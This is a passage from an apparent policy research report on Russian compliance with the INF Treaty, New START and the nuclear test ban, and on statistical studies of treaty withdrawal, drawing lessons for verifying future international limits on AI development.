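Russia at first said it had looked into the American complaint and considered the case closed. After the United States published the missile's Russian designation in November 2017, Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but described it as an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M system, which was legal. It said the missile had flown less than 480 km in a maximum-range test in September 2017. According to Coats, Russia would not answer questions about the longer flights from the fixed launcher.

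In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to exhibit the 9M729 missile if the United States would show that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missiles and their launchers. Russia still showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists on 23 January. Russian officers said the 9M729 was slightly longer than an older, permitted missile only because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away, calling the event a publicity exercise. They were right that it could not settle the question, since nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at its canister.

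The war in Ukraine has since produced better evidence. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites Ukrainian officials who said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025 and twice in 2022. One reportedly flew more than 1,200 km. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but Reuters also reviewed images of debris from a village more than 600 km from Russian territory. Two fragments were marked 9M729, and Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, found the parts consistent with the missile. Russia could in theory have extended the missile's range after 2019, but the simpler explanation is that the 480 km figure was false.

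Russia made three accusations of its own. One concerned the target missiles, some of which fly about 1,000 km, that the United States uses to test its missile defences. The treaty allowed old rocket stages for such research, and the targets have never carried warheads.

Russia also argued that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. The definition, read literally, comes close to covering them. The United States replied that a drone is a reusable aircraft that releases its weapons and flies home, and that the negotiators had not meant to ban such aircraft.

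Russia's most serious complaint was about missile defence launchers. The American base in Romania uses a land version of the Mk-41 launcher, which on ships can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as interceptors. Washington said the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk. It also had a legal defence, because the treaty covered launchers of ground-launched missiles and the Tomahawk was then a naval missile. The Congressional Research Service accepted this reading but thought Russia would be hard to convince, since the treaty did not require any visible difference between the two versions.

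Later events made Russia's worry look more plausible. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 launcher on land. The US Army now has a mobile launcher, Typhon, that uses a variant of the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawks. Neither fact proves that the launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawks.

Baker calls Russia's allegations that the United States violated their arms treaties relatively minor or tenuous, and NATO declared the United States fully compliant. The timing also weakens Russia's complaint about the launchers in Romania as an excuse for the 9M729, because the Romanian base became operational in May 2016, about eight years after the missile's first reported test.

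### Staying in a treaty it disliked

Russia had always been open about its unhappiness with the treaty. In a 2007 post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, Jane Vaynman recalls that Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had sounded out Washington about withdrawing in 2005. In 2007 he told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave so that it could counter missiles in Iran, Pakistan and China. Russia and the United States were then almost the only countries barred from having such weapons. That year Russia, with American support, proposed opening the ban to every country with missiles of this kind, but no one else joined.

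Vladimir Putin also threatened in 2007 to leave the treaty over American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic, but Russia never used the exit clause. Coats believed that Russia wanted "to keep the United States constrained while it quietly built and deployed" the missiles. This is an inference about motive, but it is consistent with the fact that the United States deployed no missiles of this type while it remained a party. Russia may also have wanted to avoid alarming Europe by withdrawing openly.

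Iran has similar reasons to stay in the NPT while limiting inspections. Russia's years of public complaints were at least a warning that the treaty had become a burden.

### The American exit and the Russian moratorium

Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. He cited Russia's violation and China, which had never been a party and was building up its intermediate-range missiles. In December the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its participation the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August.

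NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)* (2019) backed the American decision to withdraw and held Russia solely responsible for the treaty's end unless it destroyed its 9M729s. The United States had a much better case for leaving the INF Treaty than for leaving the JCPOA, because Iran was within the JCPOA's limits when the United States left. But withdrawal was an odd punishment, because it let Russia openly deploy the missiles it had deployed in secret, as well as letting the United States build its own.

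Putin then announced a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). NATO governments rejected the offer almost at once because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. The United States reportedly told its allies in 2019 that four Russian battalions had the missile.

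In October 2020 Putin added an offer of mutual checks. Russia would let inspectors confirm that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and in return would inspect the American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. The checks would have addressed Russia's main complaint about the United States but done much less for Europe, because a missile with a range of perhaps 2,500 km can reach most European capitals from elsewhere in Russia.

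A Russian draft agreement of December 2021 had a similar imbalance. It would have barred both countries from deploying such missiles abroad or anywhere on their own territory within range of the other country. That would have kept American missiles out of Europe but allowed Russian missiles west of the Urals, from where they cannot reach the United States. The United States still said in January 2022 that it was willing to start talks, but it broke them off after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

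Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. Its foreign ministry cited the arrival of Typhon launchers in the Philippines and Australia for exercises. Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025) also describes an American plan, announced in 2024, to station long-range weapons in Germany from time to time. Putin had said this would make him abandon the moratorium. The moratorium's terms applied region by region, and by those terms Russia had a better case in Asia than in Europe, where Washington was still reviewing the plan for Germany.

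The 9M729 strikes on Ukraine that Reuters reported began 17 days later. By then Russia also had the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile that it had first fired at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, gives its range as probably about 3,500 km and notes that the US government traces it to the RS-26, a missile that the treaty's definitions had not covered.

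Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, said the Oreshnik went on combat duty in his country on 17 December 2025. Nine days later Lewis and two colleagues published commercial satellite images of the likely site, a disused airfield five kilometres from the Russian border. Belarus Partisan's *Oreshnik Missile in Belarus* (2026) cites an estimate of up to ten launchers. Murdoch's *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat* (2026) reports that Ukraine's intelligence chief said in September 2026 that units of a Russian brigade equipped with the missile were in Belarus. The satellite images show how much outsiders can now find without inspectors, although both governments had announced this deployment in advance.

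### A concealed violation and AI limits

Baker examined the three American–Russian nuclear treaties that had extensive verification and found only one accusation of a secret and serious violation, which concerned the 9M729 missile. The case is therefore poor evidence that Russia cheats on every agreement, but better evidence of what Russia will do when it has come to dislike a limit, can disguise a violation as legal and sees an advantage in remaining a party.

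The alleged development began a few years after inspections ended in 2001, which is consistent with Russia cheating because the inspectors had gone. But Russia's view of its neighbours' missiles was changing in the same period. Even while inspections continued, the inspectors were confined to declared sites, and their permanent post was at a ballistic missile factory, not at Novator. The case therefore cannot show how Russia would behave under an AI agreement with continuing inspections.

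A state could easily copy the launcher trick under a development limit that capped the compute used in any single training run. It could train a model up to the cap, then present further training of the same model as a separate run, also under the cap. Each run would be legal, but together they would produce a model the agreement was not meant to allow. The INF Treaty judged a missile by what it could do, rather than by what it did in one test. Negotiators could take a similar approach by counting all the compute that went into a model and its predecessors. Inspectors would still have to prove that two runs involved the same model, much as the Americans had to link two sets of tests to the same missile.

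They would also have far less time. Russia took about eight years to go from the first reported test to deployment, whereas a state can use a trained model almost at once.

The INF Treaty had nothing like the JCPOA's snapback of sanctions, so an injured party could do little beyond complaining to a commission or withdrawing. If withdrawal were the only remedy in an AI agreement, a government that caught another cheating would have to choose, as the United States did over Russia's 9M729 missile, between tolerating the violation and ending the limit for everyone.

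## Case history: Russia, New START and the nuclear test ban

Russia was much more open about New START and the test ban than about the missile it allegedly built in breach of the INF Treaty. In 2023 it announced that it was suspending New START and revoking its ratification of the CTBT, and said it would still respect the limits. If such promises hold, a state might keep to an AI limit even after the treaty behind it collapses, but other governments would need a way to know that it was doing so.

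### Counting warheads

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, including those not in use. Liang and Kimball explain in *New START on the Brink* (2026) that the cap of 800 stopped either side from keeping a large reserve of launchers that it could use to break out of the treaty. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Both countries met the caps by the February 2018 deadline.

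Warheads are hard to count because several can sit under one missile's nose cone. New START was the first treaty to let inspectors count them directly. When inspectors arrived at a base, they received a list of how many warheads each missile there carried, then chose one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) calls these Type One inspections. Each side could make ten a year, plus eight visits to sites that held only non-deployed weapons.

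Ten missiles a year is a small sample of the several hundred that each side deployed. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one such missile (1 − 0.9^10). If it had put them on one missile in a hundred, the chance would have been about 10 per cent. The inspections were therefore a better deterrent to widespread cheating than to a few extra warheads.

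Twice a year the two governments also exchanged figures for their whole forces, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between these exchanges, each notified the other when a missile moved into or out of deployment. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counts 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications from February 2011 to about 2020. The treaty allowed the two countries a combined 36 inspections a year, so they used nearly all of their quota.

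Russia continued to let American inspectors visit its bases and count its warheads after it seized Crimea in 2014 and throughout the dispute over the INF Treaty, even though the two countries disagreed about most other issues in those years.

### From a pandemic pause to suspension

In March 2020, the two governments agreed to stop inspections because of COVID-19. Donald Trump's first administration offered only a short extension of New START, tied to a freeze on all warheads and new verification. Russia replied in October 2020 that it would accept a one-year freeze if Washington added no further demands, but Washington did not want a freeze it could not verify. In February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for five years.

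Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That summer the United States tried to restart inspections, and on 8 August Russia exempted all its sites from them. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) called the exemption temporary and cited a clause in the treaty's protocol that allowed it in exceptional cases. The ministry complained that closed airspace and stricter visa rules kept Russian inspectors from reaching the United States, and that American inspectors faced no such obstacles. It also mentioned the number of COVID-19 cases in the United States.

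Russia's complaint about airspace had some basis, since Western governments had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. But the United States said its sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) adds that Russia had not announced any inspection since 25 February 2020, so it had apparently not tested whether its inspectors could get through.

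On 31 January 2023 the State Department found Russia in breach of New START for refusing inspections. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023), this was the first time Washington had accused Russia of violating the treaty. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) rejected the finding eight days later.

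Putin announced the suspension on 21 February. He said the West was seeking Russia's strategic defeat in Ukraine, and that the treaty ignored British and French nuclear weapons. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that he also said NATO experts had helped equip the drones Ukraine had used to attack Russian bomber bases, and that he mocked NATO for wanting to inspect nuclear sites in those circumstances. According to Liang and Kimball, he would resume the treaty only if Washington ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks.

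The drone attacks gave Russia a complaint similar to Iran's, that inspectors might help its attackers. Russia's complaint is weaker, because Ukraine did not need inspectors to find large bombers parked in the open at well-known airfields, and no public evidence shows that treaty data guided the attacks. Russia's stated reasons for keeping inspectors out also changed within about six months, from flights and visas to its overall relations with the West, so solving the travel problem would probably not have brought the inspectors back.

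Russia stopped sending data and notifications and refused to meet in the treaty's commission. It said it would keep to the numerical caps and continue announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. It also said it would keep to the caps, and it still published its overall totals in May 2023.

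### Judging compliance without inspectors

American officials became less confident each year that Russia was under the warhead cap. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, they thought Russia was probably under it at the end of 2022. They could not confirm that Russia stayed under it in 2023. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department judged that Russia was probably close to the cap for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits.

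The assessment relied on national technical means, such as satellites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control specialists, thinks satellites can probably check New START's caps of 700 and 800, but they cannot see how many warheads a missile carries. The State Department keeps its detailed reasoning in a classified annex, but the public part of its report suggests how analysts could have reached such a judgement.

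Analysts could start from Russia's last declarations and follow changes visible from outside. Russia reported 1,474 deployed warheads in March 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. That September it reported 1,549, one below the treaty's cap. When a submarine goes in for a long refit, crews unload its missiles, and their warheads no longer count as deployed. The total rises again when a submarine returns to service. A Russian Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles with up to six warheads each, so a single boat could change the total by as many as 96. A country so close to the cap could exceed it for a few months just by rotating its submarines. It could also exceed it deliberately. The public evidence does not show whether Russia did either.

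A large increase would be much harder to miss. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Crews would have to move the warheads out of storage and open the missiles one by one, and submarines would have to return to port in turn. This would probably take many months.

The State Department concedes that data and inspections would not have removed all doubt about the exact number, but Russia did nothing to reduce that doubt. As late as December 2024, Russia repeated that it would keep to the caps but declined to discuss American concerns or provide information about them. The State Department also judged that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security.

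The United States could make these estimates because it had more than a decade of declarations and nine years of inspections that had checked them. An AI agreement that lost its inspectors in its first year would leave no such baseline. The margin for error would also be smaller, because even one secretly trained model might be what the agreement was meant to prevent, while fifty extra warheads make little difference to the balance between two arsenals of this size.

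### An offer to keep the caps

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's caps for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. He did not offer to bring back inspections or data exchanges. Trump said in October that this sounded like a good idea. In January he told *The New York Times* that "if it expires, it expires" and that he would make a better agreement, according to NTI's *The End of New START*.

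Washington never formally answered. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, describes reports of talks in Abu Dhabi in the treaty's last days about an informal six-month arrangement. The Kremlin confirmed the talks, but American officials did not. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

The United States had some reason to be unenthusiastic about the offer. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, complained that New START had left out Russia's tactical nuclear weapons, which far outnumber America's. Trump also wanted China in any new agreement, and China refuses to join talks on reductions while its arsenal is so much smaller. Accepting the offer would have postponed any American response to China's build-up in return for a Russian promise that the United States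 could check only roughly.

On the other hand, Washington would have given up very little by agreeing to keep the caps for a year. It had already gone without inspections since 2020. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could, so the caps restrained Russia more. Even a simple acceptance would have given the United States a clear promise to cite if Russia broke it.

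On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the caps only as long as the United States did not exceed them. He said he had reason to think Washington was in no hurry to do so. Six days later Christopher Yeaw, a senior American official, said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to that effect, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*.

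Lavrov's condition may be hard to meet. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the US Navy had disabled to comply with New START, with work to begin after 1 March 2026. Neither government is now required to give the other any data, so each has to estimate whether the other is still within the caps.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua published the full text of their declaration, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which has four short points. In the last, they reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and say their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration contains no numbers or dates and does not mention New START. The Korea Times reported that Putin said afterwards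 that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, lowered expectations further. According to RIA Novosti, he told reporters that the summit might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or with China as well. The Russian newspaper Kommersant also reported that he thought it rash to treat stability as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of arms were appearing.

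Russia held back, but so did China, which still opposes three-way reductions, and the United States, which had let Putin's offer lapse. The declaration is therefore evidence that the three governments will talk about nuclear risk in general terms, but it provides very little evidence about whether Russia would accept a new limit.

### Revoking ratification of the test ban

Russia and the United States both signed the CTBT on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. The US Senate voted against ratifying it in October 1999, and Russia ratified it in June 2000. In October 2023 Putin said Russia could "mirror" the American position. Both houses of parliament approved revoking Russia's ratification with no votes against, and he signed the revocation into law on 2 November.

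The legal effect was small because the test ban treaty was not in force. Russian officials blame the United States for that, according to Kommersant. This is only partly fair, since China, Iran and North Korea, among others, have not ratified it either.

Russia stayed in the test ban treaty's verification system, although it had withdrawn from New START's. It hosts about thirty of the 337 stations and laboratories planned for the treaty's monitoring network, and said after revoking its ratification that it would keep them running. In November 2026 Russian experts joined about 250 specialists in Namibia to practise on-site inspections, which the treaty will allow only once it is in force. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, described the exercise in an interview with Kommersant.

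The difference has a fairly simple explanation. A seismic station reveals almost nothing about Russia's forces unless Russia tests a weapon, and the network also gives Russia data on other countries' explosions. American inspectors at a missile base learn about Russian forces on every visit. Russia could learn similar things by inspecting American bases, but it seems to have decided it could do without those inspections.

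### The moratorium and very small explosions

Russia says it still observes the testing moratorium that the Soviet Union declared in 1990. Its foreign ministry repeated this in September 2026, according to the Russian state outlet RT. Russia has not openly tested a nuclear weapon since the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States last tested one in 1992.

The United States accuses Russia of conducting very small nuclear tests in secret. In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, said Russia was probably not observing its testing moratorium to a "zero-yield" standard. The State Department later went further, concluding in its reports that Russia had carried out experiments that produced a nuclear yield. Russia denies this, and the United States has not published its evidence.

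Weapons laboratories in both countries conduct legal "subcritical" experiments, in which ordinary explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. If a chain reaction starts and releases even as much energy as a few kilograms of TNT, the experiment breaks the American zero-yield standard. The monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of about a kiloton (a thousand tonnes of TNT) and can detect considerably smaller ones in many places, but an explosion of a few kilograms is far too weak. A state can also muffle a larger test by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which is called decoupling. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment meant to make such tests easier to spot, though the main concern was alleged Chinese testing rather than Russian.

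The lack of detections by the monitoring stations therefore neither supports nor refutes the American accusation. Only observers or instruments at the test sites could settle it. If the accusation is true, Russia has kept to the test ban only where other governments could detect a violation, which is much less reassuring than its declared moratorium.

### American preparations to test

In the speech that suspended New START, Putin had already said that Russia must be ready to test nuclear weapons if the United States did, according to DW's *Putin blames war on West, suspends nuclear disarmament pact* (2023).

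On 29 October 2025 Trump said he had told the Department of War, as his administration calls the Pentagon, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant explosive tests and others thought he meant missile tests, and statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle which he meant. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said the tests he had in mind would not involve nuclear explosions.

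On 5 November, a week after Trump's announcement, Putin said Russia had no plans to depart from its obligations under the CTBT but would respond if the United States or another signatory carried out a full test. He also asked officials for proposals on possible preparations for testing. In September 2026 his foreign ministry was still calling Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti.

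The experts in Losey (2025, *Experts*) thought full American nuclear tests would backfire, because other countries would test too and use the chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. This argument gives the United States a reason not to conduct such tests even if it does not trust Russia.

The American accusation makes the moratorium more fragile. If the US government believes Russia is already conducting very small tests, it could take "an equal basis" to mean doing the same. Russia, which denies conducting any tests during the moratorium, could then treat the American tests as the first breach and respond with larger ones, and each government could believe it was only responding to the other.

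### Restraint or leverage

| | New START, 2023–2026 | Test ban, since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What Russia gave up | Inspections, data, notifications and meetings | Ratification |
| What it says it kept | The caps and launch notices | The moratorium, its signature and its monitoring stations |
| Its stated reason | Western policy on Ukraine, and British and French weapons | The United States never ratified |
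| Its condition for continued restraint | The United States stays within the caps | The United States does not test |
| American doubts about its compliance | A small excess of warheads in 2024 | Very small secret tests |

In both cases, Russia kept the limit itself and dropped whatever it thought the United States valued or had failed to match, which was not always verification. One interpretation is that Russian restraint can outlast the treaties that first required it. For three years after Russia suspended New START, American intelligence saw no large increase above the caps, although Russia had the spare warheads and the missiles to carry them. Russia has refrained from open nuclear tests for much longer.

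Russia probably gave up little by showing this restraint. Several experts quoted in Russia Matters' *Is There Life After New START?* (2026) make similar points. Pavel Podvig, a Russian arms control expert in exile, doubts that Moscow would worry much about whether the United States had 1,550 warheads or 3,550. He thinks Russia values nuclear treaties largely because they show it to be America's equal. Nicole Grajewski of the Carnegie Endowment expects Russia to keep its strategic forces fairly stable and compete in areas that are cheaper and less regulated. If Downs and colleagues are right, Russia's restraint is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a more demanding limit.

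The other interpretation is that Russia used verification as a bargaining chip. *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty*, from the Polish research institute PISM, argued at the time that Russia was threatening an arms race to extract concessions over Ukraine. Putin's own terms support this interpretation, as does Ryabkov's 2023 statement that Russia would not discuss arms control separately from its other disputes with Washington. If so, Russia gained very little. The United States did not end its support for Ukraine in return, and France and Britain did not join any talks.

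The evidence best fits a combination of the two interpretations. Russia kept the caps because it had little use for more warheads, and it stopped the inspections because it knew the United States wanted them. Its motives would be easier to judge if relations improved and the United States stayed within the caps and offered inspections on equal terms. If Russia still refused, the desire for leverage over Ukraine would explain little of that refusal.

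The most worrying part of this record for an AI agreement is that a dispute over something else ended the inspections. Russia might accept visits to its data centres in a calm year and stop them after a new round of sanctions, while insisting that it was still under the limit. The monitoring stations for the test ban have fared better so far, partly because they can send data without the host country admitting a foreign delegation. This is a further reason to count a state's chips early, while visits are still possible, and to rely afterwards on checks that need less cooperation. Russia could still switch off equipment on its own territory, but the other parties would know that it had.

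## Comparative and statistical studies of compliance and withdrawal

Judging whether North Korea, Iran and Russia leave or break agreements more often than other governments requires a comparison across many more treaties and states than their nuclear histories cover. Several political scientists have made such comparisons, though most of the treaties in their data have nothing to do with weapons.

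### How often states leave

States rarely leave treaties, but they do it more often than the publicity around a few cases suggests. Between 1945 and 2004, governments registered with the United Nations 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties, compared with about 32,000 ratifications. From 1975 on, there was roughly one withdrawal every ten days. Older treaties were more likely to have lost a member. Of those concluded in the late 1940s, 14 per cent had lost at least one by 2004, compared with 3.5 per cent of all treaties concluded since the Second World War.

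Many of these withdrawals were routine, as when a government leaves an outdated labour convention because it has joined the replacement. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) focuses on contentious exits, in which one state leaves and the others remain bound. For 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, Schmidt counted 74,255 ratifications and 572 contentious exits, fewer than one per hundred ratifications.

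The NPT has been even more stable. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea left in the treaty's first fifty years. The NPT has about 190 members, so that is one exit in several thousand country-years of membership.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* uses data on withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and finds that organisations generally survive the loss of one member, though the danger grows with the share of members that leave. But a limit on AI development could keep nearly all its members and still fail if the state that left was one of the few able to train the most capable models.

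### Restraint or self-selection

Members of the NPT pursue nuclear weapons less often than non-members. The treaty may restrain them, or the countries that joined may be mostly those that never wanted the bomb. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these explanations by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, then comparing members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes their method.

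They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any year, and a member 1.14 per cent. If those chances stayed constant for twenty years, about three in four non-members and one in five members would pursue them at some point.

The result is the best statistical evidence that the NPT works, but it depends on how well the model accounts for governments' desire for nuclear weapons, which they have good reason to hide. However, CSIS reports that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. The data are also limited. Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programmes began, so reclassifying a few cases can change a result. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

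The North Korean and Iranian cases do not contradict the estimate, because even a treaty that cut the risk by five-sixths would leave some members seeking nuclear weapons. Iran also resembles a type of member that CSIS describes, where one set of leaders joins the treaty and later leaders have nuclear ambitions but find it hard to leave. The Shah's government ratified the NPT in 1970, and the Islamic Republic inherited the obligation nine years later.

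Self-selection also makes it hard to measure the effects of treaties outside security. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), under which states promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the rule restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, compared with 76 per cent for states that had not. Part of this gap arose before states signed, so the comparison overstates the treaty's effect. Among states that later signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in the few years before signing, because the IMF usually urges a country to accept the rule once it has removed its restrictions.

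Von Stein then modelled the decision to sign together with what states did afterwards, so that a hidden factor, such as a government's belief in open markets, could influence both. Self-selection accounted for 31 to 95 per cent of the rule's apparent effect. Signing made a country 13 per cent less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, and made almost no difference in the second.

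Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both select willing members and restrain them once they join. They also object that von Stein's method relies on strong statistical assumptions. Neither side tested its argument on arms control, where violations are much easier to hide than restrictions on payments.

If von Stein is right, the effort required to join an agreement may do more to secure compliance than the promise itself, because governments that intend to cheat will not make that effort. This is another reason for an AI agreement to count a state's chips before giving it any benefit, much as Iran had to ship out uranium before it received major sanctions relief. But a limit on AI development would also need to include the states that such a test screened out, as Brewster's point about excluding violators implies.

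### What leaving costs

Schmidt also measured how other governments react to an exit by looking at how often they then joined further treaties to which the leaver already belonged. The study covers the first contentious exit from each treaty, 222 in all. It compares the change among the remaining members with the change among similar states outside the treaty, which removes trends that affected both groups.

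After a state left a treaty, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer such treaties over the next seven years. For an average treaty with 25 members, that means about 29 fewer ratifications out of 368. States outside the treaty also knew about the exit but did not noticeably change their behaviour. Cooperation had not generally fallen before the exit, which makes it less likely that the decline was due to relations that were already deteriorating.

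This fits neither of the main theories of reputation very well. If a state had one reputation, outsiders should have become wary too. If it had a separate reputation for each subject, the damage should have stayed within the treaty's subject, but exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation in other fields. The governments that hold an exit against a state seem to be the ones it let down by leaving.

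A change of leader made little difference to this effect, although Brewster's argument about new governments would suggest otherwise. France is a partial exception. After Charles de Gaulle withdrew France in 1966 from a NATO agreement on stationing troops, its allies joined fewer treaties with it, but by 1972, two years after his death, they were joining as many as before.

Experiments suggest that people judge a country's reliability by both its own record and its leader's. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth, 2018) reports experiments in which survey respondents predicted whether a country would stand firm in a dispute. The country's past conduct strongly affected their predictions. The leader's own conduct had a moderate effect, which was larger when the leader was described as having more influence over decisions.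 The experiments did not test diplomats or treaty compliance, but they suggest that other states might trust a new Russian government somewhat more than Putin's while still counting Russia's past conduct against it.

Schmidt's results can be applied to arms control only with caution. Just nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. The study leaves out two-party treaties, such as INF and New START, and its data end in 2010. It also measures whether governments sign new treaties together, not whether they comply with them, and it cannot include secret violations.

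If the pattern holds for arms control, the American exit from the JCPOA should have hurt Washington's standing mainly with Iran and the other participants, and less with North Korea, which was never part of the deal. Iran's president said at the time that the exit had destroyed mutual trust. Pyongyang's comments on Libya suggest that outsiders sometimes draw lessons from what happens to others, but NATO's bombing of a government that had disarmed was far more dramatic than a withdrawal from a treaty.

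### Oversight in arms control agreements

Studies of arms control alone have much smaller samples. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) classifies 128 arms control agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, from a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Oversight in the rest ranged from a right to raise concerns, through self-reporting, to independent checks. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent checks in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

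Those figures are useful but rough. The researchers produced them at a two-day workshop and counted every agreement equally, regardless of importance. Their "independent" category includes the INF Treaty, which the two parties checked themselves. The zero for the 2000s is also debatable, because in 2006 five Central Asian states agreed to a nuclear-weapon-free zone that requires them to accept the IAEA's stronger inspections. Even so, an AI agreement without any verification would clearly not be unusual.

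*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), from the same workshop, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. The scores reflect features such as how many checks an agreement has, how deep they go and whether they happen automatically. The team chose how much weight to give each feature, so the order of the agreements matters more than their exact scores.

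| Agreement | Verification score | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 | Expired on schedule in 2009 |
| New START | 56.8 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 | The US left in 2019, citing a Russian violation |
| JCPOA | 48.8 | The US left in 2018, and Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 | The US left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
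| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 | In force |

The four highest scores all belong to agreements with Moscow or Tehran. These governments have accepted some of the most intrusive verification in the history of arms control.

Governments insist on strict verification when they distrust each other and the weapons matter a great deal. Such agreements would be fragile anyway, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the last column that inspections make treaties collapse. Von Stein compares this kind of error to judging a drug by the health of the people who choose to take it, when mostly sick people do. A treaty's survival also doesn't prove that its members comply. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ weapons programme for years after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors.

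### Do autocracies cheat more?

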